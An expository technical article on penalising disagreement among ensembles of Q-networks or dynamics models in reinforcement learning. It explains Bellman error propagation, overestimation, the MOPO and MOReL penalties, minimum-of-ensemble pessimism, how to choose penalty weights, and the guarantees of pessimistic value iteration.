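# Penalising disagreement among Q-networks to keep reinforcement-learning agents out of unfamiliar states

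## Value functions, ensembles and what counts as unfamiliar

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Many methods train a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, but these estimates can be badly wrong in situations that the training data cover poorly. One remedy is a disagreement penalty. The designer trains several such networks on the same task and subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between their estimates from the agent's reward or value estimates. This lowers the scores of actions on which the networks disagree, so the agent tends to keep to what its data cover. Researchers have studied the idea mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. A smaller body of work concerns safety in environments that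 the agent has not met before.

### Q-functions and the Bellman target

At each step the agent is in a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number measuring how well the step went. The environment then moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms also multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps a little over a third of its weight.

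The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. An agent with the correct Q-function for the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Most interesting tasks have too many states to list every value in a table, so a neural network, called the Q-network, estimates the values.

Nobody can supply the network with correct Q-values to imitate. Q-learning gets round this with a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. For each recorded transition from s to s′, the algorithm computes a Bellman target

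y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves toward y. Where actions are continuous, as motor torques are, a search over all of them is impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the policy, to output actions that the Q-network rates highly.

The last term of the target is the network's own estimate, and this is how errors spread. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the effect into an inequality. Let ζₖ be the total error after k rounds of training, meaning the gap between the estimate and the true optimal value, and let δₖ be the gap between the network's output in round k and the target it was fitting. Then

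ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of the expected ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Each round of updates adds a new error to the discounted error from the next state. If each new error is at most δ, the bound on the total error rises towards δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. Kumar and colleagues expect δ to be large for states and actions outside the training data, because training never directly reduces the error there.

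Errors in the values of unfamiliar states also spread to familiar ones. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues used data from a policy that mostly walked to the bottom-right corner, while the goal was at the bottom left. Standard Q-learning updates spread large errors from cells with little data to cells with plenty.

### Why the errors run upward

Random errors in the value estimates do not cancel out, because the Bellman target uses the highest estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a simple example in which m actions all have the same true value and each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one exceeds the true value by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third with two actions and about 0.82 with ten.

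Overestimation also occurs when the errors are not evenly spread. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered m equally good actions whose value estimates average out to the true value but have a mean squared error C. They proved that the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whether the errors come from noise, an inflexible network or missing data. In their curve-fitting examples, a more flexible function matched every sampled point but had larger errors between the points, and the overestimation grew.

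Overestimation can make a policy worse because the errors differ from action to action, which can change how the actions rank. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. On Atari video games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the deep Q-network (DQN), then a leading algorithm, often predicted far more reward than its policy collected. In two games where the excess was extreme, scores dropped as the overestimation began. Their solution, Double DQN, selects the next action with one network and scores it with an older copy. This helped, but ten years later *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still described it as only a partial solution.

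An agent that keeps acting in its environment can also correct an overrated action by trying it, receiving a poor reward and lowering the estimate at the next update. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed dataset rules this out. If an action is missing from the data, no recorded transition can contradict its inflated value. Training also pushes the policy toward actions the Q-network rates highly, so the policy learns to take these overrated actions, and the errors build up with each round of training.

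Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the failure by training soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, on recorded expert behaviour in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The trained agent's actual returns were negative, while its Q-values were large and positive. A bigger dataset would have reduced ordinary overfitting, but it did not shrink this gap. Levine and colleagues reproduce the experiment and describe an "unlearning" effect in which the return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) repeats the diagnosis and says that double Q-learning and similar stabilisers reduce the overestimates only slightly.

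Unfamiliar actions cause the problem during offline training. Levine and colleagues point out that standard Q-learning and actor-critic methods query the network only at states in the dataset, so only the actions in the targets can be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar states cause problems later, when the trained policy takes the agent to them. A penalty applied during such training therefore keeps the agent out of unfamiliar states indirectly, by lowering the value of actions that depart from the recorded behaviour.

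### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the ensemble

A penalty meant for unfamiliar states should depend on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more of it. It should not depend on aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. After ten thousand pulls of a slot machine, for example, the next payout is as unpredictable as ever, but the average payout is known almost exactly. A Q-value is also an average, so a gamble that the agent has sampled thoroughly can have a well-determined Q-value and should not be penalised.

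Training one network to output the variance of its own predictions is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs, as Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. The network learns this variance from the training examples, so the variance reflects the noise in those examples, and nothing in the training makes it large for inputs unlike them.

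A deep ensemble is a set of networks, called members, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The mean of their outputs is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. Plentiful data pull the members toward the same answer, but where data are sparse, their initial differences can survive. The idea comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which fits each model to its own random resample of the data. Deep reinforcement learning has mostly dropped the resampling. Levine and colleagues note that different starting weights are enough to make the networks differ, and that earlier work saw little gain from proper resampling.

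The members of a typical Q-ensemble learn from identical data and differ largely because of their random initial weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, found this sufficient in their own experiments but warned that it would not work in every situation. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably disagreement rises with novelty.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

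The word covers at least three different properties of a state.

The simplest definition of an unfamiliar state is one the agent has rarely or never visited. Early theoretical algorithms relied on visit counts. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) cites the example of R-MAX, which assumes the maximum reward in any state with few visits so that the agent goes there and learns the actual reward. Counting suits a small, finite set of states, but in a continuous state space hardly any state occurs twice, so a simple count would classify almost every state as unfamiliar.

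A state can also be improbable under the distribution that produced the training data. This is the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution". A density model fitted to the data can estimate the state's probability without relying on exact repeats of the state.

Finally, the data may not determine the value of acting in a state. Disagreement among Q-networks estimates only this third property, although all three often occur together.

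Disagreement among Q-networks need not coincide with how unfamiliar a state is. After a corridor in a delivery robot's building is repainted, the camera images are improbable under the training data, but if the Q-networks have all learned to ignore wall colour, their estimates will still agree. The robot may also have passed a doorway many times without ever entering it. That state is familiar, but the value of going through the door is unknown, so the Q-networks may disagree about it.

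Whether an agent should respond to novelty itself or only to disagreement about value depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues consider it a major drawback that novelty bonuses do not depend on reward, since an exploring agent may then pursue details irrelevant to its task. When the aim is caution, this independence from reward can be an advantage, because a designer worried about hazards that the reward data never recorded may want the agent to react to novelty even where every Q-network gives the same value.

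Unfamiliarity also depends on the policy the agent intends to follow, so a dataset that is ample for one policy can be useless for another. Theorists measure this with a concentrability coefficient, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes as a gauge of how well the training distribution covers the states that a target policy visits. In Kumar and colleagues' version, the coefficient is at its minimum of 1 when the only policy considered is the one that generated the data. A large coefficient means that the learner needs more samples, and according to Steier, an infinite one makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions.

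### Offline learning, online learning and new environments

The penalty has a different job in each of the settings where researchers apply it.

In offline learning, the agent must learn a policy for an environment from a fixed set of transitions recorded there, such as the treatment histories of past patients, without trying any actions itself. Steier distinguishes this from online learning by coverage, which an online agent creates by exploring and an offline agent gets only from the dataset. Because the offline agent cannot correct its errors through experience, the penalty on disagreement among Q-networks serves as a substitute for that correction.

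An online agent can correct an overestimated Q-value by trying the action, but it has to make the mistake first. A penalty can limit overestimation in the meantime, or keep a physical robot from crashing into walls at full speed. But an agent that avoids everything uncertain may never collect the data that would resolve the uncertainty. Some systems train offline first and then continue online. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes how such an agent encounters states and actions it has no data on, where inaccurate Q-values lead to arbitrary updates that can destroy a good initial policy.

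Deployment in a new environment is harder still, because the agent may meet states that no behaviour in the training environment could have produced. Mistakes compound after deployment even when the environment stays the same. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy trained to imitate the correct action in every recorded state. If it makes mistakes at a rate ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to a state where more are likely. When the learner can also obtain correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with Hε, a hundredfold difference for a task of a hundred steps.

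### From exploration bonus to penalty

Researchers first built Q-ensembles to make agents explore more. Bootstrapped DQN, by Osband and colleagues, attached ten output "heads" to one shared network, each of which estimated the Q-function. At the start of each episode, the agent picked one head at random and followed it until the episode ended. If that head overestimated the value of an untried route, the agent tried it. Disagreement among the heads drove exploration only through this random draw, with no explicit bonus. Across 49 Atari games, the method reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN.

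Chen and colleagues turned the disagreement into a bonus. Their agent takes the action with the highest value of

μ(s, a) + λ · σ(s, a)

where μ is the mean of the members' Q-values, σ is their standard deviation and λ sets how adventurous the agent is. With ten members and λ at 0.1, this rule scored highest in 30 of 49 Atari games against three rivals, bootstrapped DQN among them. Optimism of this kind is deliberate, and van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish it from the overestimation described above, which they call "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". A bonus sends the agent where it lacks data. Overestimation can send it anywhere.

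The disagreement penalty reverses the sign of the exploration bonus. Levine and colleagues explain that where an exploring agent might use a value one standard deviation above the mean, an offline agent would use one standard deviation below it. The reversal makes sense because an exploring agent that overrates an action loses one trial and gains information, whereas an offline agent that does so builds the error into its policy.

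A few months before Chen and colleagues published their bonus, Kahn and colleagues had used model uncertainty to make a robot more cautious. They noted that others had used the bootstrap for exploration but, to their knowledge, not for safety. Their networks predicted collisions from camera images and were not Q-networks, but the principle was the same. They added λ times the standard deviation to the collision estimate and multiplied the resulting probability by a penalty that rose with the square of the speed, so the robot slowed down when the predictions were uncertain.

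In simulation, a small drone using this rule collided at lower speeds during training. To test whether the uncertainty estimate was responsible, Kahn and colleagues replaced it with a constant. A small constant did not make the drone safer, and one large enough to do so made it much worse at its task, so the benefit did not come from slowing the drone everywhere. On a radio-controlled car, the rule reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, a modest result from only two complete runs. A real drone also crashed less often but never quite reached its intended speed. Kahn and colleagues suggested that the cautious drone may have settled into a poor strategy because it did not seek out better ones, or that its uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic.

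## How the disagreement penalty is computed and where it is subtracted

Computing the penalty requires a mean, a standard deviation and a weight. Suppose five Q-networks each estimate the value of two routes an agent can take. Their estimates are 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8 for a familiar route, and 14, 6, 12, 9 and 14 for an unfamiliar one. The means are 10 and 11, so an agent that compares only the means takes the unfamiliar route.

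The standard deviations, which measure how far the estimates typically lie from their mean, are about 0.14 and 3.10. A cautious agent can rank the routes by their lower confidence bound (LCB):

LCB(s, a) = μ(s, a) − λ · σ(s, a)

The penalty is the exploration bonus of Chen and colleagues with the sign reversed. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the bound is 9.99 for the familiar route and 10.69 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent still takes the unfamiliar route. With λ at 1, the bounds are 9.86 and 7.90, and the agent takes the familiar route. The agent switches at a λ of about 0.34, where the unfamiliar route's extra unit of expected value no longer makes up for its extra disagreement. If the unfamiliar route is in fact worth 11, every agent with a higher λ loses a unit of reward by avoiding it.

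### Four places to subtract the penalty

In an actor-critic algorithm with a Q-ensemble, training runs as follows:

1. The designer creates N Q-networks and a policy network.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′).
3. The policy proposes an action a′ for each next state, and every member estimates Q(s′, a′).
4. The algorithm computes a Bellman target from these estimates and trains every member toward it.
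5. It adjusts the policy toward actions that the ensemble rates highly in the recorded states.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until training ends. The agent then acts in the environment.

The penalty can enter through the reward in step 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic form as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is some measure of uncertainty. Everything after this point is ordinary reinforcement learning on altered rewards, so a designer can use any algorithm.

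It can also enter through the Bellman target in step 4:

y = r + γ · [μ(s′, a′) − λ · σ(s′, a′)]

Low values then spread backwards through the targets, just as overestimates do. After enough rounds of updates, the agent avoids an action because it leads to an uncertain state many steps later.

In step 5, the designer can have the policy maximise the LCB in place of the mean:

maximise the average over recorded states s of μ(s, π(s)) − λ · σ(s, π(s))

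where π(s) is the action the policy chooses. Used alone, this leaves the targets unpenalised, so the Q-networks can still learn inflated values from one another's errors. Many algorithms therefore penalise both the target and the policy's objective.

Finally, the agent can apply the penalty when it acts, by choosing

a = the action with the highest μ(s, a) − λ · σ(s, a)

Kahn and colleagues' collision-avoiding robot worked this way. The designer can change λ without retraining, but any errors that training built into the Q-values remain. The subtraction also affects only the ranking of the currently available actions. If the agent is already in a state so unfamiliar that the members disagree equally about every action, the penalty doesn't change which action it chooses.

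### Penalising the reward: MOPO and MOReL

The best-known reward penalties come from two 2020 algorithms that use an ensemble of dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains several such models on the recorded data, then runs the policy in short simulated episodes that start from recorded states. At every step, the policy picks an action, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state and the reward, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty λu(s, a) from that reward. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on the recorded and simulated transitions together.

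The members of a dynamics ensemble learn to predict the next state, which is recorded in the dataset, whereas Q-networks learn from targets that contain their own estimates. Disagreement among dynamics models concerns a single step and is measured in the units of the state, such as metres or radians, while disagreement among Q-networks concerns the whole future under a particular policy and is measured in units of reward. During training, the policy also visits states that the dynamics models simulate and the dataset lacks, so the penalty can act on unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. The penalty would vanish if the models were perfect, even though the Q-values could still be wrong.

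Yu and colleagues preferred dynamics models partly because they believed ensemble uncertainty estimates were well developed for ordinary prediction but worked poorly for value functions.

Their justification for the penalty starts from the error of a single simulated step. Let G(s, a) be the true expected value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the true expected value of the real next state. To get from the policy's return in the model to its return in reality, imagine following the model for j steps and the real environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return by one discounted error G. Adding up these changes gives

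true return = discounted sum, along the simulated path, of r(s, a) − γ · G(s, a)

Computing G requires the true values. But if u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error, and a constant c converts that error into a loss of value, then |G| is at most c·u. Setting λ to γc makes the penalised return in the model a lower bound on the true return. The policy with the highest penalised return then has a true return at least as high as any other policy's true return minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The policy that produced the data should have a small penalty, so the learned policy should do about as well or better.

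The practical version of MOPO departs from this proof. Each model outputs a standard deviation for its own prediction, and u is the largest of these across the ensemble. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It does not measure disagreement between the models, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods is typically ensemble disagreement. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Lu and colleagues later tried several other ensemble measures within MOPO.

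Yu and colleagues compared their u with actual disagreement, measured as the largest distance between one model's prediction and the ensemble average. The two penalties gave nearly equal returns on two ordinary offline datasets. On two tasks that required new behaviour, MOPO's penalty, which uses the predicted standard deviation, did somewhat better. In one of these tasks, a simulated cheetah had to jump, although the models had learned only from data on running. The average return was 4,017 with MOPO's penalty, 3,577 with disagreement and −981 with no penalty. On one of the ordinary datasets, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged. In these tests, using a penalty made more difference than the choice of measure, and it helped mainly where the policy had to leave the data.

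MOPO beat the best recorded episode on the jumping task, which scored 1,809. It also learned to steer a simulated ant 30 degrees away from its recorded direction. It failed at 60 and 90 degrees, where its average returns were below those of the best recorded episodes. On D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets for simulated locomotion and maze tasks, it did best on varied data and worse on data from a single mediocre policy.

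*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Four dynamics models predict the next state, and the disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward. Formally, the agent enters an extra state called HALT, which it cannot leave. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this truncation and MOPO's approach a negative bonus. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground.

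Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and compared the return that the pessimistic model predicted with the return in the real simulator. Reaching HALT added no negative reward in these runs, so the only penalty was the reward lost by stopping early.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the pessimistic model | Return in the real simulator |
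|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No cut-off | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a low threshold, the model underestimated the policy's performance, and the policy was poor because the agent had too little room to improve. With a very high threshold or none, the model overestimated the policy's performance. A threshold equal to the largest disagreement in the dataset worked best. On 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 points, against 36.6 for MOPO, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The algorithms also train the policy differently, so the gap does not show that a hard cut-off is better.

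Researchers still use the gradual form. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's reward penalty with another training method, proximal policy optimisation, to train policies for real robots.

### How one source of uncertainty can count many times

MOPO can subtract its penalty from every reward because each uncertainty estimate u covers one step. Disagreement among Q-networks already includes uncertainty about later steps, so subtracting it from every reward counts the same uncertainty repeatedly.

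Take a path on which the members agree about every reward except one that lies k steps ahead, where their estimates have a standard deviation of σ. That reward enters the Q-value at the start with a weight of γᵏ. The disagreement at the start is therefore γᵏσ, and an LCB taken there subtracts

λγᵏσ

Now suppose that the designer subtracts λ times the Q-disagreement from every reward along the path. After t steps, the uncertain reward is k − t steps away, so the disagreement is γᵏ⁻ᵗσ. Seen from the start, the penalty at that step has a further discount of γᵗ, which brings it to λγᵏσ whatever t is. The same deduction occurs at every step from 0 to k, for a total of

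(k + 1) · λγᵏσ

With γ at 0.99 and the uncertain reward 50 steps ahead, the LCB subtracts about 0.61λσ and the reward penalty subtracts about 31λσ in total. Although discounting should make distant uncertainty matter less, the reward penalty's total deduction grows with distance until the uncertain reward is about a hundred steps away, where it reaches 37λσ. An agent trained with the reward penalty would therefore avoid long routes with a single uncertain step near the end, even if a moderate λ was chosen to allow them.

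Bellman targets can cause the same problem. If each member trains toward a target based on its own estimate, the disagreement propagates back along the path and every target subtracts it again, k times in this example. If all members train toward one shared target and the earlier steps are well covered by data, the members agree again one step before the uncertain reward, so earlier estimates include the deduction only once.

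One-step penalties avoid this repetition, but they can still subtract more than an LCB. Suppose that 100 rewards have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, and there is no discounting. Some errors cancel out, so the sum of the rewards has a standard deviation of only 10σ, and an LCB subtracts 10λσ. Penalising each reward separately subtracts 100λσ, as if all the errors ran in the same direction. That may suit MOPO, whose proof has to cover the worst case, but it means that the same λ penalises uncertainty far more heavily in the reward than in an LCB.

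### The minimum of several networks as a hidden penalty

Many algorithms penalise disagreement without computing a standard deviation. Clipped double Q-learning, a common feature of actor-critic methods, trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman target. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) extended this to N networks in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Their method, SAC-N, uses the lowest of the N estimates in both the target and the policy's objective.

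If the members' estimates behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an approximation by the statistician Royston gives their expected minimum:

expected minimum ≈ μ − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) · σ

Here π is the number 3.14, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. Taking the minimum therefore amounts to using an LCB whose λ depends on N. It subtracts about 0.60 standard deviations from the mean with 2 members, 1.56 with 10 and 3.03 with 500. When An and colleagues trained ten members on a running task, the gap between the mean and the minimum was highly correlated with the standard deviation, as the formula implies.

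In the two-route example, the minimum values are 9.8 for the familiar route and 6 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent takes the familiar route. The deductions from the mean are 0.2 and 5, or 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations. The formula gives an average of 1.19 standard deviations over many five-member ensembles, but a single ensemble can easily differ from that.

Taking the minimum means the designer doesn't have to choose λ directly, but a larger penalty requires many more networks. Going from 10 members to 500 does not quite double the penalty. An LCB can apply the same penalty with a few members by raising λ, although a standard deviation computed from so few is a noisier estimate. The minimum also depends entirely on the lowest member, so one badly trained network can determine the value of an action.

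Some algorithms add an explicit penalty to the hidden one. Ensemble Std, which Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, propose, uses the target

y = r + γ · [minimum of the members − α · σ(s′, a′)]

where α is the extra penalty weight. With exactly two members, the minimum equals their mean minus their standard deviation, if one divides by the number of members as in the two-route example. On a two-network algorithm, Ensemble Std is then an LCB with a λ of 1 + α, so even a small α comes on top of considerable pessimism. (The 0.60 above is lower because it refers to the standard deviation of the underlying distribution, which two draws understate on average.) Soffair and Katz train the policy on the members' mean, so within a recorded state the policy pays no direct price for picking an action on which they disagree.

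A penalty can steer a policy toward familiar states only if it differs between state-action pairs. SQT, an earlier method (Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues, 2024), averages the standard deviation among its Q-networks over the whole batch and subtracts a multiple of this average from every target. A transition on which the networks agree is therefore penalised as much as one on which they disagree widely. This can counter overestimation in general, but it does not single out unfamiliar actions. In online tests, SQT beat TD7, a strong actor-critic algorithm, by 7% to 20% on three simulated robots. Against the older TD3, it gained 32% and 4% on two of them and nothing on the third. These comparisons used each run's best snapshot, which favours unstable methods. They support using a more pessimistic target, but they do not show that penalising unfamiliar states helps.

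### Variance or standard deviation

A designer can instead penalise the variance (the standard deviation squared), but the weight then has different units. If Q-values are in points, the standard deviation is also in points, while the variance is in points squared. In the two-route example, the variances are 0.02 and 9.6, and the choice of route changes at a weight of about 0.10.

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the task. The standard deviations grow tenfold along with the means, so an agent that penalises the standard deviation still changes its choice at a weight of 0.34. The variances grow a hundredfold, so the weight at which an agent that penalises the variance changes its choice falls to about 0.01. An agent with a variance weight of 0.05 would therefore take the unfamiliar route before the rewards are multiplied and the familiar one afterwards.

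Variance also widens the contrast between small and large disagreements. The unfamiliar route has 22 times the standard deviation of the familiar one, but 480 times its variance. A variance penalty is therefore very small for mild disagreement and large for extreme disagreement. Variance is also mathematically convenient because the variances of independent errors add up, unlike their standard deviations.

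Even a standard deviation has to be converted to units of reward when it comes from dynamics models. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty about states, u, from the reward, so λ has to express how much a unit of state error could reduce the reward. If a joint angle were measured in degrees instead of radians, u would change, and λ would have to change with it.

### Setting the penalty weight

Theory gives a value for λ only under conditions that practical systems do not meet. One option in MOPO's proof is to let u bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to the same event. If rewards lie between -1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is then 99. But MOPO's practical u is a different quantity that may be above or below the true error. Yu and colleagues therefore tried λ at 1 and 5 and kept whichever gave the best final performance,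 with other values for two datasets. Their final settings range from 0.5 to 5.

That search relied on running the finished policies in the simulator. Kidambi and colleagues also used trial runs in the real environment to set MOReL's parameters, though not to train the policy. Someone learning from hospital records has no such trial runs and must choose the weight from the data alone. The published scores show what these penalties can do with a well-chosen weight, but not that a designer could find it this way.

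In their offline experiments, Soffair and Katz added Ensemble Std to TD3+BC, an algorithm that also pushes the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and tested four weights. The table shows the average improvement over TD3+BC alone on four simulated robots, grouped by the quality of the policy that produced the data.

| Data from | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 7.1% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
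| Partly trained policy | 4.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Expert policy | 2.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% |

Every average is positive, which suggests that a moderate penalty on top of the minimum does little harm. Soffair and Katz conclude that noisier data need a higher α, but the figures support this only loosely. The best α is 1 for random data and 0.1 for the partly trained policy, but it rises again to 0.5 for expert data, and on random data 0.2 did almost as well as 1. Scores also varied widely between runs. On expert data, one robot's baseline was 92 with a standard deviation of 30. When they tested two-network algorithms online, the gains were largest at an α of 0.2, averaging 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for soft actor-critic. But at that setting, soft actor-critic's average return with one of the six robots dropped from about 6,300 to 4,500.

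Another approach is to put disagreement on a common scale before using it. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, does this with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets thresholds from held-out data without assuming a particular distribution. UNIQ trains an ensemble of value networks, which estimate the value of a state and not of a state-action pair. It then calibrates their disagreement in three steps:

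1. It sets aside some of the recorded transitions and measures the ensemble's error on each, as the absolute difference between V(s) and r + γV(s′), where V is the ensemble's mean value.
2. It finds a number q that is at least as large as a chosen proportion of these errors.
3. It divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by q.

Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the disagreement and q by ten, so their ratio stays the same. A ratio above 1 means the members disagree by more than the ensemble's usual error, which Upadhyay treats as a sign of poor coverage. The statistical guarantee covers the held-out errors as a group. Upadhyay states that dividing by q rescales the disagreement for the whole task and guarantees nothing about an individual state. Random rewards or transitions also enlarge the held-out errors, so a noisy environment can make q large and the ratio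 small for reasons unrelated to coverage.

The ratio controls how optimistically UNIQ values each state. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates a state's value by averaging over recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. IQL favours the better actions to the same degree in every state, but UNIQ favours them less where the ratio is high. UNIQ also subtracts a separate disagreement penalty, weighted by κ, from the Bellman target. This penalty uses the raw standard deviation rather than the calibrated ratio, so the calibration does not determine κ. Upadhyay chooses κ for each task from held-out data.

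On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 points against 81.6 for IQL, with gains from 0.1 to 8.1 points. EDAC, a more elaborate ensemble method by An and colleagues, averaged 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times the memory. The IQL and EDAC scores come from published reports, not from runs alongside UNIQ.

Upadhyay's tests of individual components, which used one training run each, give less support to the subtraction itself. With κ set to 1 on every task, UNIQ scored 77.4 on one walking dataset and 13.7 on a hopping dataset with very mixed behaviour. With κ set to 0, which removes the penalty from the target, it scored 82.5 and 58.1. Removing the penalty therefore gave better scores than the large penalty on both tasks, though Upadhyay takes the results as evidence that no fixed κ suits every task. Choosing κ separately for each of four tasks raised the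 average score only from 57.7 to 59.4. Removing the calibration had a much larger effect on the hopping dataset, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results. Upadhyay names automatic selection of κ as the next step.

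## The case for penalising disagreement among many Q-networks

Supporters of large Q-ensembles hold that an agent should avoid an action when its value is uncertain, not merely because it is new. Suppose a delivery van's records include trips at 30 and 50 kilometres an hour but none at 40. A rule against new actions would forbid driving at 40, even though Q-networks trained on those trips will probably agree closely about its value. An and colleagues argue that it is better not to hold an agent back from new actions whose values the networks can predict with confidence.

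This position needs a reason to think that subtracting uncertainty produces good policies, and a reason to think that disagreement measures the right uncertainty.

### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) starts from how luck misleads an agent that trusts its estimates. Suppose the agent must make a single choice between one good action, which has an average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, and twenty poor actions, which have an average reward of 0 and appear once each. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.1, but there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty rewards from the poor actions exceeds 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest observed average will therefore nearly always pick a poor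 one, because it has so little data on those actions.

Suppose we subtract 3/√n from each average, where n is the number of times the action appears. The good action's average falls by 0.3 and each poor action's falls by 3. A poor action then ranks first only if its one payout is above roughly 3.7, and the chance that any of the twenty has a payout that high is well under 1%.

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman update, which is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, and subtracts a penalty Γ:

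Q̂(s, a) = T̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

V̂ is the value that the algorithm has already computed for the following step, and T̂V̂ is the update as estimated from the data. The policy takes the action with the highest Q̂. Write TV̂ for the update that someone with full knowledge of the environment would compute. The theorem requires that

|T̂V̂(s, a) − TV̂(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a)

for every state, every action and every step at once. If this holds, then

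value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

The proof follows one quantity, ι(s, a) = TV̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), which is how far the penalised estimate lies below the true update. The estimate T̂V̂ can be at most Γ too high, and the subtraction cancels that, so ι is never negative. If T̂V̂ was already Γ too low, the subtraction makes it 2Γ too low, so ι is never more than 2Γ. The rest is a comparison of both policies with V̂ at the starting state, which serves as the algorithm's forecast of its own return:

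1. Along the learned policy's path, the true update exceeds the estimate by ι at each step. The policy's real return is the forecast plus the sum of these gaps, so it is at least as high as the forecast.
2. The learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so the forecast is at least as high as it would be for the best policy's actions. Along the best policy's path, the forecast can therefore fall short of the true value by at most the sum of ι, and hence by at most twice the sum of Γ.

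The learned policy does at least as well as the forecast, and the best policy exceeds the forecast by at most twice the best policy's summed penalty. The learned policy therefore falls short of the best one by no more than that amount. In the single-decision example, the bound is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Choosing a poor action would lose a full point, so the agent must choose the good one whenever the condition holds. The condition holds for all 21 actions together about 94% of the time.

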